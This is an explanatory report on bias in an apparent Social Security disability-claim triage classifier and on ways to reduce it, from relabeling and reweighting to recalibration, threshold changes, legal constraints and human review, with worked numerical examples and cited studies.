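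The Social Security Administration's page on artificial intelligence, *Super intelligence at Social Security*, links to a list of the agency's AI systems and its plan for complying with M-25-21, the White House memo on federal AI. Whether the memo's testing duties cover this model depends on whether sorting a queue is a "principal basis" for a decision. SSA also used to have a stricter rule, which required a report on how staff had looked for and reduced bias in any system that affected people's rights. The National Academy of Social Insurance was unsure whether that rule would survive, because SSA had adopted it in response to Biden-era orders that the Trump administration repealed.

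SSA is expanding its use of software that reads medical records. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal support for improving IMAGEN, a tool that helps examiners find important evidence in an applicant's file. It could help people whose forms are poorly written but whose records are good, though it would do less for people who rarely see a doctor.

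The average wait for an initial decision had reached 231 days by August 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* reports that it has fallen by almost 45 days since January 2025. Shorter waits reduce the harm of a missed flag for every group, even if the model hasn't changed.

### The 2025 task force

The *Phase One Report* came from a task force that the National Academy of Social Insurance, a nonpartisan research organization, set up in 2024. Its members included claimants' lawyers, disability advocates, former SSA staff and people from technology companies. They recommended that SSA keep people in charge of disability decisions, never let AI make the final decision to deny a benefit, and aim to reduce existing bias as well as avoid new bias. They also called for independent evaluation of each tool, continuous monitoring, stricter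 purchasing rules, and oversight from outside the agency that includes claimants and examiners.

The task force's most specific advice was about people whom quick models miss. It wanted SSA to use the staff time it saves to work on claims with little medical evidence, and to train software to spot these claims and suggest what would complete them. It also wanted new tools to look for people who would normally be refused at first and win on appeal. Abt's comparison left those people out, and a model trained to copy initial decisions would tend to miss them.

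The task force also warned that if a tool highlights only favorable evidence, an examiner may treat the absence of highlights as a reason to refuse a claim. The quick disability model could have a similar effect if examiners came to assume that unflagged claims were weak, although the task force presented no evidence that they do.

The task force was more relaxed about unequal results on one point. It argued that a disability benefit differs from a job, because everyone who qualifies is entitled to one and speeding up one claim need not harm anyone else. That holds for the final decision but less so for the wait, because the same state offices handle both flagged and unflagged claims, and working on flagged claims takes examiners' time away from the others. The task force accepted that it is unfair for difficult claims to sit for months or years, and asked SSA to prevent this, but it did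 not propose a limit on how much longer one group could wait than another.

SSA also cannot easily measure such a difference by race. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that the agency has not collected data on race and ethnicity for many decades, which may be why so few of the children in Abt's audit had a recorded race. The task force called for more data collection. Until that happens, any repeat of the audit will have to predict the race of most children and many adults.

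## Reducing bias through the data and the training

When an audit finds that a classifier misses qualifying people in one group more often than in another, developers can change the training data, the words the classifier processes or the way it learns. They should start with the data, because every other method depends on its labels and information. The examples below reuse the 10,000 claims from the section on measuring errors. Group A made 8,000 of them and group B made 2,000. The classifier missed 20 percent of the qualifying people in group A and 35 percent in group B.

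### Better labels and more cases

Changing the label alone can remove most of a gap, as it did in the health cost case. An agency whose labels are past decisions can correct them by blind re-review, starting with refused claims, since some may have been wrongly refused. It should review claims from both groups. If reviewers reopen only group B's refusals, group A's wrong refusals stay in the training data, and the new labels will be biased against group A.

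Once the labels are sound, developers can next try adding files from the group whose cases the classifier misses. This helps when the group describes the same problem in different words, like the women in the earlier example who hurt their backs lifting patients in care homes. Developers can estimate the benefit before paying for more files by training on part of the group's existing files and then on all of them. If the miss rate falls from 50 to 42 to 35 percent as they use 500, 1,000 and 2,000 files from group B, more files will probably lower it further. If it stays near 35 percent throughout, the files probably lack the necessary evidence, and another 2,000 like them won't help.

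The choice of extra files can also introduce bias. Suppose the agency adds 700 files from group B, all from people who qualify. Such files rise from 15 to 37 percent of group B's training files, and a classifier that can recognize group B may flag its claims too readily. A random sample of new files avoids this, though it will contain fewer qualifying claims.

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) gives a good reason to put data first. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tried several training methods on hospital records, and almost none did better than ordinary training for any group of patients. They concluded that further improvement may require collecting more data or making the outcome less noisy.

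### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting makes some training files count more than others. The usual formula is

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Of the 10,000 claims, 20 percent are from group B, 23 percent qualify, and 3 percent are from group B and qualify. Each qualifying claim from group B gets a weight of 0.20 × 0.23 / 0.03, or 1.53.

| Claims | Number | Weight | Number after weighting |
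|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, qualify | 300 | 1.53 | 460 |
| Group B, don't qualify | 1,700 | 0.91 | 1,540 |
| Group A, qualify | 2,000 | 0.92 | 1,840 |
| Group A, don't qualify | 6,000 | 1.03 | 6,160 |

After weighting, 23 percent of each group qualifies, so belonging to group B no longer predicts refusal. During training, missing one qualifying claim from group B counts as much as missing 1.67 from group A.

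Reweighting is easy to apply and works with most kinds of model, but it distorts the scores if the difference in base rates is real. If the classifier can tell the groups apart, a claim from group B with a true 30 percent chance of qualifying will score about 42 percent, and a claim from group A with the same chance will score about 28 percent. The agency would then need to recalibrate the scores. Reweighting also adds no information, so if group B's qualifying files have no scans, counting each file one and a half times won't supply them.

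Resampling has a similar effect but changes the number of copies of each file instead of its weight. Developers would draw 460 files from group B's 300 qualifying ones, so some appear more than once, and leave out 160 of the 1,700 that don't qualify. A large language model may memorize the repeated files, and leaving files out gives the model less to learn from.

Pfohl and colleagues tested a simpler form of resampling, in which every batch of training data contained equal numbers from each group. One of their models predicted deaths among 212,140 hospital patients, of whom 8,189 were Black. Balanced batches roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients but generally did not improve predictions otherwise. The data were coded records and measurements, so results for text could differ.

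### Training on swapped text

Developers can also copy each training file, change the names, titles and pronouns to those of another group, and keep the original label. If officials refused women more often than men, "she" may predict refusal in the original files. Adding the copies makes "he" and "she" appear with the same mix of approvals and refusals. This suits a classifier that failed the swap test described earlier, but it won't close a gap that comes from missing scans, because the copies lack scans too.

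Swapping words in a text to make a believable copy is difficult. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tried two methods on a large collection of English text. One swapped words from a list. The other used a language model to check grammar, facts and context, and left a sentence alone if a swap would not make sense. A person judged 100 of each method's decisions.

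| | Word exchange: correct decisions | Word exchange: reduction in imbalance | With checks: correct decisions | With checks: reduction in imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 44% | 77% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 85% | 78% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 47% | 46% | 7% |

"Imbalance" here means how unequally the text mentions different groups. The checks worked well for gender, since many sentences use "he" or "she" without being about gender. Writers tend to mention age or religion only when it matters, so few sentences that mention them passed the checks. Medical files are likely to have the same problem with age, because an 80-year-old's notes would rarely make sense for a 25-year-old.

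The researchers then trained three language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the gender-swapped text. They compared each one with the original model and with a copy trained on the untreated text. On one test of gender bias, where zero is ideal, the largest model scored 0.112 before this training, 0.077 after training on the checked swaps and 0.016 after training on the untreated text. Without the last score, the drop from 0.112 to 0.077 would have looked like an effect of the swaps. Across all the tests, the swaps brought no consistent benefit.

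The swaps had a clearer effect when the models completed sentences about jobs, such as "The nurse is a". In the largest model, the checked swaps reduced bias for typically male jobs from 0.30 with untreated text to 0.03, but bias for typically female jobs rose from 0.10 to 0.24. Görge and colleagues attribute this partly to swapping in only one direction, from the overrepresented group to the other. An agency should therefore swap in both directions and compare the resulting classifier with one retrained on the original files. It would also need to count errors by group, which these tests of generated text did not do.

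### Removing and merging words

Classifiers can learn to use other clues to a person's group when the words that reveal it are deleted. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) deleted 20 gendered words, such as common pronouns, from about 1,300 clinical documents. They then measured how well a language model could still predict the patient's gender, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. After one pass through the training data, the deletion had lowered the score from 0.94 to −0.06, but after ten passes the score was back up to 0.88. A model already trained on clinical text recovered less, to 0.56.

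An agency that tests only a briefly trained model could therefore wrongly conclude that it has hidden gender. Race is even harder to hide with a short list of words, as the Boston nursing notes showed.

Minot and colleagues also tried a longer list, this time on intensive care notes. They ranked words by how much their use differed between men's and women's notes, and deleted them starting from the top. Removing the first 268 words cut the gender score from above 0.9 to about 0.2. To bring it near zero, they had to remove the words responsible for almost 80 percent of the total difference, which drastically shortened many documents.

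The deletions affected medical predictions less than one might expect. The researchers trained classifiers for ten common conditions, and six of them did not decline notably until deletion reached about the same 80 percent level. At the heaviest deletion, most lost between 5 and 40 percent of their score. The classifier for urinary tract infections, which was weak to begin with, lost all its predictive power. Some of the deleted words were medical, such as "hysterectomy", so a classifier that needs a patient's surgical history would decline more.

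The study shows that developers can remove many gender clues and still detect most of these conditions. It did not test whether the classifiers' error rates for men and women became more equal. Deleting gendered words also would not reduce a gap like the one in the back injury example, which came from missing scans.

Merging words is a safer edit when groups use different terms for the same thing. Developers treat "leukemia", "lukemia" and "blood cancer" as one feature, so a word-weighting model gives all three the same weight. Correcting misspellings in SSA's quick disability model would be one example. Suppose 2,000 training files contain the correct spelling of a term and 20 contain a misspelling. Twenty files are too few for the model to estimate a reliable weight for the misspelling, but once developers merge the two spellings, it can learn from all 2,020.

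Merging terms fails if they differ in ways that matter. A spelling corrector could confuse "hypertension" (high blood pressure) with "hypotension" (low blood pressure), and merging "acute leukemia" into "blood cancer" groups it with less urgent diseases. A clinician should check the list of merged terms, and developers should count errors by group before and after merging. Merging is less useful for language models, which can often work out a misspelled word from its context.

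### Penalties for unequal errors

If changes to the data leave a gap, developers can change what the model minimizes during training. A penalty adds the gap to the ordinary prediction error:

total = prediction error + λ × gap²

The developers choose λ, the weight given to the squared gap when it is added to the prediction error. Suppose one version of a model has a prediction error of 0.30 and a 15-point gap, and another has an error of 0.32 and a 5-point gap. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.311 and 0.321, so training favors the more accurate version. With λ at 2, the totals are 0.345 and 0.325, so training favors the version with the smaller gap.

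Any way of closing the gap satisfies the formula, including raising error rates. A model that misses 20 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B could meet a 5-point limit on the gap by missing 32 and 36 percent, which would leave both groups worse off.

Something like this happened in most of the experiments in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020), which covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. The models predicted deaths, long hospital stays and readmissions, mostly from coded records. The largest database held insurance data on about 8 million hospital admissions. The researchers tried six kinds of penalty at ten strengths each.

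The penalties usually reduced the gap they targeted. However, stronger penalties on unequal scores among patients with the same outcome made predictions steadily worse for every group, with few exceptions, and generally made the scores less well calibrated. One such penalty, meant to equalize scores for men and women who were later readmitted, slightly widened the measured gap at its highest setting, from 0.0056 without the penalty to 0.0069. The same kind of penalty, applied to age groups, nearly eliminated the differences between the groups' scores across all patients but made predictions much worse for every group.

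Penalties that pushed all patients' scores together, whatever their outcome, had more varied effects. In one readmission model, such a penalty raised the area under the curve for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. In other models, it either barely changed predictive accuracy or reduced it about as much as the other penalties did. An agency can't tell in advance which effect it will get, so it should try several values of λ and report each group's error rates for every value.

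The researchers acknowledge that their method may overstate the loss of accuracy. A model trained with a fixed limit on the gap instead of a penalty might lose less.

### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training seeks the lowest possible error for the group with the largest error. It doesn't require equal results across groups, which is meant to avoid making everyone worse off. Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of the claims and group B the rest, and a change to the model would cut group A's average error by 0.02 but raise group B's by 0.05. Ordinary training would accept the change because the overall average error would fall by 0.006. Worst-group training would reject it if group B already had the larger error.

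In 2021, Pfohl and colleagues tested five versions of worst-group training on five prediction tasks. The ordinary model predicted hospital deaths less accurately for some groups than others, with an area under the curve of 0.85 for women, 0.78 for men, and 0.73 for the youngest and oldest patients. Yet worst-group training rarely helped any group. Applying it to age groups made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

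One likely reason is that the group with the largest error isn't always the one the model serves badly. About 4 percent of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6 percent of those aged 30 to 44. Common outcomes tend to produce a larger average error than rare ones, so training focused on older patients even when their error could hardly be reduced further. The version that adjusted for this difference did the least damage. Training a separate model for each group improved calibration for some younger patients but otherwise seldom beat training one model on everyone.

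### Hiding the group from the model

Some methods try to remove group information from the numbers a model uses to represent text. For word embeddings, developers find the direction that separates words such as "he" and "she", then remove that direction from every other word's embedding. If each word had only two numbers and the first represented gender, "nurse" might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing gender gives (0, 0.8), which developers rescale to (0, 1).

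Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, applied this to intensive care notes. Some of their models predicted deaths and 25 conditions from text alone, and others from text and vital signs. They compared the altered embeddings with a method that adjusts decisions by group after training, without changing the model. They did not try the two together.

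Adjusting decisions generally reduced the gaps in error rates more than altering the embeddings did, but it made predictions less accurate. Altering the embeddings improved accuracy in a few tasks, though Chen and colleagues stress that they did not see this consistently. Some groups were very small. The test data for predicting deaths included 60 Asian patients, so if they died at the 13 percent rate of the training data, that group's miss rate was calculated from only about eight deaths.

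Adversarial training is meant to do the same thing in a language model. Developers train a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's internal numbers, and they train the model to make those predictions fail while it continues to learn its main task.

Zhang and colleagues did this with the clinical language model from their blank-filling tests, then rebuilt the 57 classifiers that use it. Before the change, 13 of the classifiers found significantly different shares of the true cases among men and women, and afterwards 9 did. Chance may explain some of that drop. The number with significantly different false positive rates stayed at 20, and the number with unequal flag rates stayed at 25. Accuracy hardly changed.

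The method also failed to hide gender. The second network could no longer predict it, but a new classifier trained afterward could. The researchers suggest that the second network was too small for the language model it was testing, and that building one of similar size would be impractical. An agency that uses adversarial training should therefore check the result with a newly trained classifier.

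If the method fully succeeded, a model's output would contain no information about the group, so the model would flag both groups at the same rate, even when 25 percent of one and 15 percent of the other qualify. Zhang and colleagues consider equal rates a poor goal in health care. They suggest applying the method later, when developers train a classifier for a specific task, because it could then target error rates instead.

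### Telling a prompted model to ignore the group

Agencies that prompt a large language model often can't retrain it, so they may add an instruction like "ignore the applicant's race and gender". *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on 65 short cases that called for a yes or no, such as whether to approve a loan. Each case had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and one that mentioned neither.

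The table gives the average distance between a model's answer to the full case and its answer to the version without race or gender. The unit is the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 can raise a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 79 percent.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
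| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those the models gave when they really lacked the information. The first three instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, but both models still favored Black applicants. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favored men at first and favored women after the instruction to answer as if it didn't know. The redacted copy removed the significant differences between groups, but the individual answers were still far from those given without the information.

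A separate call to the model removed the significant differences between groups. The researchers sent only the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model, then gave its answer to the copy that had the full case. Both models tested mostly adopted that answer. An agency can more simply redact the file first and use only the model's answer to the redacted version. It should redact with software it has tested, because when Qwen wrote its own redacted versions, most still contained gendered pronouns.

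These were short invented cases, and both models are now old. Real claims contain many more clues, and redaction would remove only the obvious ones. Redaction can also remove facts that matter, such as a patient's sex when the complaint is pelvic pain.

Other recent studies also give little support to using instructions to reduce bias. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that models named a patient's sex less often when they were allowed to decline, but differences in diagnosis remained. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added one sentence about equity to medical questions that did not describe the patient's background. In response, all 47 models tested sometimes invented a race, age or social situation for the patient. Most of these additions were harmless, but some changed the recommended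 answer.

Telling a model which groups to ignore may also leave out the ones that matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit of emergency triage that compared the priorities models assigned with what happened to the patients. Mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history, age and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while mentions of race, language and insurance did not, so an instruction to ignore race would not have addressed the problem.

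### When the labels are wrong

Every method that adjusts training measures success against the labels. Pfohl and colleagues warn that fairness measures can mislead when the recorded outcome is a biased stand-in for the real one. The labels in the adversarial experiment were mostly billing codes, which Zhang and colleagues treated as correct. The drop from 13 gaps to 9 therefore mainly means that the classifiers found patients with a code more evenly. Some patients without a code may have been just as ill.

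A clearer case is the earlier example, in which examiners wrongly refused 10 of the 100 qualifying people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B, and the classifier copied every decision. If those 40 files all lack a scan and the classifier has learned to refuse files without one, it makes no errors when measured against the examiners' labels.

| Method | Why the real gap remains |
|---|---|
| More files from group B | New files without scans have the same wrong label |
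| Reweighting or resampling | The classifier matches every label, so its measured error is zero under any weights |
| Swapping or removing names and pronouns | The refusals depend on the missing scan |
| Merging terms | No spelling or synonym supplies the scan |
| Penalty for unequal errors | The measured gap is zero, so the penalty is zero |
| Worst-group training | Neither group has any measured error to reduce |

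Methods that bring the groups' flag rates closer together, including fully successful adversarial training, are a partial exception. The classifier flags 90 of the 200 applicants in group A and 70 of the 200 in group B, so equal rates would require 20 more flags in group B. But the labels don't show which of the 130 refused people qualify. If 20 of them were chosen at random, about five would qualify, and the real false negative rate in group B would fall only from 30 to 25 percent.

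A prompted model that was not trained on these decisions might flag many of the 30, but it would score worse than the original classifier against the old labels. If reviewers corrected the 40 labels first, the agency could compare the two models fairly, and developers could retrain the original on correctly labeled examples of valid claims without a scan.

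## Reducing bias after training: thresholds, recalibration and referral

An agency that can't retrain a classifier can still convert its scores to more accurate probabilities, change the threshold for flagging a claim, refer some cases to staff, or stop using the classifier for some or all claims. These changes are inexpensive, and they work on a supplier's closed model as long as it returns a score. But they add no information about the claimant. The agency also has to use labels to choose them, so wrong labels will produce a wrong adjustment.

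### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each score with a probability that better matches what happened in past cases. The usual method works with log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and estimates an intercept and a slope from labeled cases:

log odds of new score = intercept + slope × log odds of old score

The intercept moves all the scores up or down. In the earlier calibration example, 200 claims from group B had scores of about 30 percent, but 80 of them (40 percent) qualified. An intercept of 0.44 with a slope of 1 raises a score of 30 percent to 40 percent.

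The slope changes how spread out the scores are. A slope of 0.5 with no intercept turns 10 percent into 25 and 90 into 75, which helps when scores are too extreme. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* found this fault in a model of prolonged opioid use when the researchers ran it on veterans' records. The model underestimated risk for patients with low scores and overestimated it for those with high scores. A check such as the "calibration factor" in *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* could miss this fault. The factor is a group's average predicted risk minus its average outcome, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

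Recalibrating one group has the same effect as giving it a separate threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent and only group B gets the intercept of 0.44, a claim from group B needs an original score of about 39 percent, while a claim from group A still needs 50 percent. The order of claims within group B stays the same as long as the slope is positive, so recalibration won't help if the classifier ranks those claims badly.

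Making scores more accurate can also reduce how many people are flagged in a disadvantaged group. The VA's STORM model scores patients' risk of an overdose or suicide-related event, and clinicians use the scores to choose patients for case review. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among veterans* (2023) reports that Black patients were less likely than white patients with similar scores to have a recorded serious event within six months. Recalibrating by race would therefore lower Black patients' scores and select fewer of them for review. That would be a mistake if the difference arose only because hospitals were less likely to record these events for Black patients.

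### Why recalibration worked for opioids and not for alcohol

In *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, Thompson and colleagues (2021) tested a classifier that reads hospital notes. They used its original 1,000 cases and another 53,974 from a second health system. The false negative rate was 0.32 for Black patients and 0.17 for white patients. Recalibration removed the gap and barely changed the groups' other error rates.

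The gap probably wasn't due to chance. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (2021), a related study, counted 336 Black and 196 white patients with opioid misuse at the second hospital. If the two error rates apply to those patients, the classifier missed about 108 Black patients and 33 white patients, and the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 8 to 22 percentage points.

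The missed Black patients were also sicker. They had higher risk scores for death and readmission than the missed white patients, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients the classifier found. Counting missed patients therefore understates how much the gap could have harmed Black patients.

A small change in a false positive rate can create a lot of work when a condition is rare. The second hospital had 17,232 Black patients without recorded misuse, so 100 more false flags would raise their false positive rate by only 0.6 percentage points. A hospital that makes the same adjustment should count the extra flags as well as measure the rates, and should test the adjustment on patients whose records were not used to choose it.

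Recalibration had a different result in a classifier for unhealthy alcohol use, where measures of bias improved little or not at all. The model underestimated risk for Hispanic compared with white trauma patients. Among medical and surgical patients, it underestimated risk for Black compared with white patients, and for people aged 18 to 44 compared with older ones. Its developers adjusted the intercept, then the slope, then both. They concluded that developers should assess bias early.

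Neither study establishes why the results differed, so this explanation is inference. The opioid classifier may have had the kind of error that recalibration can correct. About a third of the patients in its training data misused opioids, compared with 1.1 percent at the second hospital. *External validation* reports that the classifier predicted too many cases there until the researchers recalibrated it. By that study's counts, misuse was more than twice as common among Black patients (1.9 percent) as among white patients (0.8 percent). A single correction based on the hospital's average could leave Black patients' scores too low, and a separate intercept would fix that.

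The alcohol classifier may instead have lacked evidence. If nobody asks a young heavy drinker about alcohol, the notes contain nothing to raise the score, and the patient will rank below many people who don't drink heavily. Adjusting the intercept or slope can't change that order. The opioid classifier relied on terms such as "heroin" and "substance abuse", which are hard to misread, whereas a note about "a few beers" could describe almost anyone.

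An agency can check which problem it has by listing the scores of the people its classifier missed. If group B's missed claims mostly score between 35 and 49 and the threshold is 50, an adjustment may be enough to catch them. If most score below 5, the agency should re-examine the files and the training data. The alcohol study supports early testing because a team that finds the problem before launch can still change the files and the training data.

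### Moving the threshold

In the 10,000-claim example, the classifier missed 20 percent of qualifying people in group A and 35 percent in group B. Suppose the agency lowers group B's threshold until the classifier finds 45 more qualifying people, and false flags rise from 85 to 170. Group B's false negative rate falls to 20 percent, and its precision falls from 70 to 59 percent (240 / 410). The table compares this with two other changes, using invented figures for group A.

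| Thresholds | Missed in A | Missed in B | False flags (A / B) | Claims on the fast track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 35% | 300 / 85 | 2,180 |
| Lower for B only | 20% | 20% | 300 / 170 | 2,310 |
| Lower for everyone | 12% | 20% | 600 / 170 | 2,770 |
| Lower for B, higher for A | 23% | 20% | 230 / 170 | 2,180 |

Lowering the threshold for group B alone equalizes the false negative rates but raises that group's false positive rate from 5 to 10 percent. This takes some extra staff time if the classifier is used for a fast track, but if it is used to detect fraud, it would put another 85 honest people from group B under investigation.

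Making both error rates equal across groups is harder. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) explains that the best solution must be a combination of error rates that the classifier can achieve for every group. If the classifier distinguishes qualifying claims better in group A, the agency has to give up some of that advantage. In this example, the agency could match the two groups by wrongly flagging 300 more people in group A at random, without helping anyone in group B.

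Lowering the threshold for everyone also brings group B's miss rate down to 20 percent, without using anyone's group in the decision. But group A's miss rate falls too, so a gap of 8 points remains, and the fast track has to take 590 more claims. In a real example, *External validation* reports that lowering the opioid classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.35 raised the share of cases found from 78 to 86 percent but reduced precision from 72 to 67 percent. That means about 50 more of the 628 patients with misuse were found, and roughly 75 more patients without misuse were flagged.

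Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan (2024), in *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, searched for a shared threshold more systematically, though their model used survey answers instead of text. For each characteristic, such as sex or race, they tried thresholds from 0 to 100. Among those at which the model found at least 70 percent of cases and was at least 50 percent accurate, they chose the one with the smallest differences in error rates between two groups.

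The method handles one characteristic at a time and produces conflicting thresholds. For the better of the researchers' two neural networks, the best threshold was 5.9 for race, 22.7 for sex and 45.6 for income. They combined five such thresholds in a weighted vote, but all five apply to the same score. If a flag needs more than half the weight, the thresholds for race and marital status together carry enough to produce one, and the vote is equivalent to a single threshold of 5.9.

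The vote raised the number of cases found from 29 to 38 of the 41 in the test data, but it also raised false flags from 175 to about 640. The reported improvement for race is very uncertain because the test included only three Black people with the disorder. The original threshold found one of them and the new one found all three. Yaseliani and colleagues acknowledge that so few cases limit what the result can show.

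### Using a person's group in the decision

To use separate thresholds, an agency must know each claimant's group and use it to decide that person's case. In the United States, a public agency that set thresholds by race would probably be breaking the law. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and left government bodies few reasons to treat individuals differently by race, mainly to remedy specific violations of the Constitution or a statute. The Court held Harvard, a private university, to the same standard under Title VI, so hospitals that take federal money face the same problem.

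A threshold of 39 for one group and 50 for another has the same effect as giving every member of the first group 11 extra points. In *Gratz* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a university's policy of automatically adding points for applicants from minority groups. An agency could argue that recalibrating by race only makes the scores accurate, but it would still be classifying people by race. Courts are somewhat less strict about classification by sex and considerably less strict about classification by age or disability, although statutes also limit the use of these characteristics.

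Changes that apply to everyone carry less legal risk. Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that an organization doesn't discriminate when it revises a process or removes an unnecessary barrier out of concern for fairness, because it isn't preferring one person over another. On that view, SSA could correct misspelled medical terms for all applicants after finding that the misspellings put one racial group at a disadvantage. An agency could also choose a lower threshold for everyone after comparing error rates by race.

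Kim wrote before the 2023 decision, and the Court may go further. Banks (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, warns that the Court's insistence on colorblindness could lead it to invalidate laws that require, or even permit, a response to unequal results from AI. Meanwhile, a presidential order has reduced the pressure to respond by directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order does not itself forbid an agency from lowering a threshold for everyone.

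EU law also makes it difficult to set separate thresholds by ethnicity. The Race Equality Directive covers social security and health care, and it has no general exception that lets an agency justify direct discrimination. It allows countries to adopt positive action to prevent or compensate for disadvantages. But in *Kalanke* (1995), a case about sex and hiring, the EU's Court of Justice rejected automatic preference for one group, and a lower threshold for one group would also apply automatically.

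Data protection law is another obstacle because it restricts fully automated decisions based on ethnicity or health. The AI Act's exception for correcting bias allows only temporary use of such data, so it suits an audit better than a threshold that needs every claimant's ethnicity for as long as the classifier runs.

Britain's Equality Act is slightly more permissive. Section 158 lets an organization take proportionate action to help people overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. An authority might use it to defend a lower threshold for one group, but would have to explain why a change for everyone would not have worked.

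### The leveling-down objection

In the last row of the threshold table, moving 130 fast-track places from group A to group B brings the groups close to equality. This gives a quick decision to 45 more qualifying people in group B and 60 fewer in group A. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2023) object that many fairness methods close a gap by harming the better-served group, or even every group. In cancer screening, a method that equalizes detection rates may miss tumors that the original model would have found.

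They propose setting a minimum for each group instead, such as finding at least 80 percent of the people who qualify. In the example, lowering the threshold for everyone would meet that minimum, with 88 percent found in group A and 80 percent in group B. *OxonFair* (2024) describes software that can enforce such a minimum and demonstrates it on skin images with a minimum of 70 percent. The software can also prevent leveling down while it narrows a gap. If it meets the minimum by setting separate thresholds for each group, the legal problem returns.

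*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defends equality by arguing that an agency can pursue it and also set a baseline for each group, which rules out making the better-served group worse off. This answers the objection when the agency can help one group without taking from another. Some philosophers add that an inequality can be wrong because of how it arose, even if removing it benefits nobody. That is a stronger reason for apologizing or changing the process than for delaying a sick person's payment.

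Another reply is that places are often limited. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes the leveling down that a shortage makes unavoidable from the additional harm caused by a badly chosen method. If an office can fast-track only 2,180 claims, helping more people in group B will usually mean helping fewer in group A. But wrongly flagging 300 people at random to match two error rates would harm them without helping anyone else.

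An agency that sets a minimum must also decide which measure it applies to and how high it should be. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "leveling up" doesn't specify what should reach the minimum. The agency could choose the share of qualifying people found, precision or accuracy, but the earlier examples showed that accuracy can look fine while a group does badly. The original classifier would have met a 60 percent minimum for the share of qualifying people found, despite its 15-point gap. For a fast track, the most defensible approach is to set a high minimum for that share, add capacity where possible, and publish what each group gains or loses.

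### Sending uncertain cases to staff

An agency can have staff read the claims that score just below the threshold instead of moving the threshold. This avoids false flags, but it helps only people whose scores fall in the range that staff review.

Suppose staff read every claim that scores between 30 and 49. Of the 400 qualifying people missed in group A, 300 are in that range, compared with 60 of the 105 in group B, whose files contain less evidence. If staff recognize 80 percent of the qualifying people in that range, the false negative rate falls from 20 to 8 percent in group A and from 35 to 19 percent in group B. The gap narrows from 15 to 11 percentage points, but a qualifying person in group B is now 2.4 times as likely to be missed as one in group A, up from 1.75 times.

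The agency can reach more of the people with low scores by also referring files that lack certain information, such as a scan or a condition that the software can match. It can do this without knowing anyone's group. Group B's claims would be referred more often, so the agency needs enough staff to keep referrals from sitting unread for weeks and delaying those claims further.

Evidence on whether reviewers correct a model's errors is mixed. In the health cost case, doctors' judgment raised the Black share of enrolled patients by less than a percentage point. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without a model, the clinicians diagnosed 73 percent correctly. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations of the predictions did not significantly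 help.

Experienced staff can reduce disparities in some settings. Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions by child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who see a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The workers reduced it to 9 points, and told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and allowed for what the score left out. The study compared investigation rates, so it doesn't show that the workers made fewer mistakes.

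The way software presents its output can also affect whether it biases people's decisions. Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022) asked 954 people, including 438 clinicians, to respond to written summaries of mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias by race or religion. When they received a biased model's recommendations on whether to call the police, they were more likely to call for Black and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the model only flagged a risk of violence.

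None of these studies involved benefits examiners, who may behave differently. The results still give an agency good reason to have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the score, and to measure how often reviewers correct the model's errors in each group. A reviewer who reads only a machine-written summary, or who has two minutes per file, is unlikely to catch many of those errors.

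### Narrowing the use or stopping it

If an adjustment fails on new files, the agency can restrict the classifier to cases it handles well. It might use the classifier for cancer and spinal injury claims but have staff sort mental health claims, or let it process typed forms but not scanned handwriting. It could also let a high score speed up a claim but never let a low score count against one. The agency should count errors again after any restriction, because one group may have most of the excluded claims and so wait longer.

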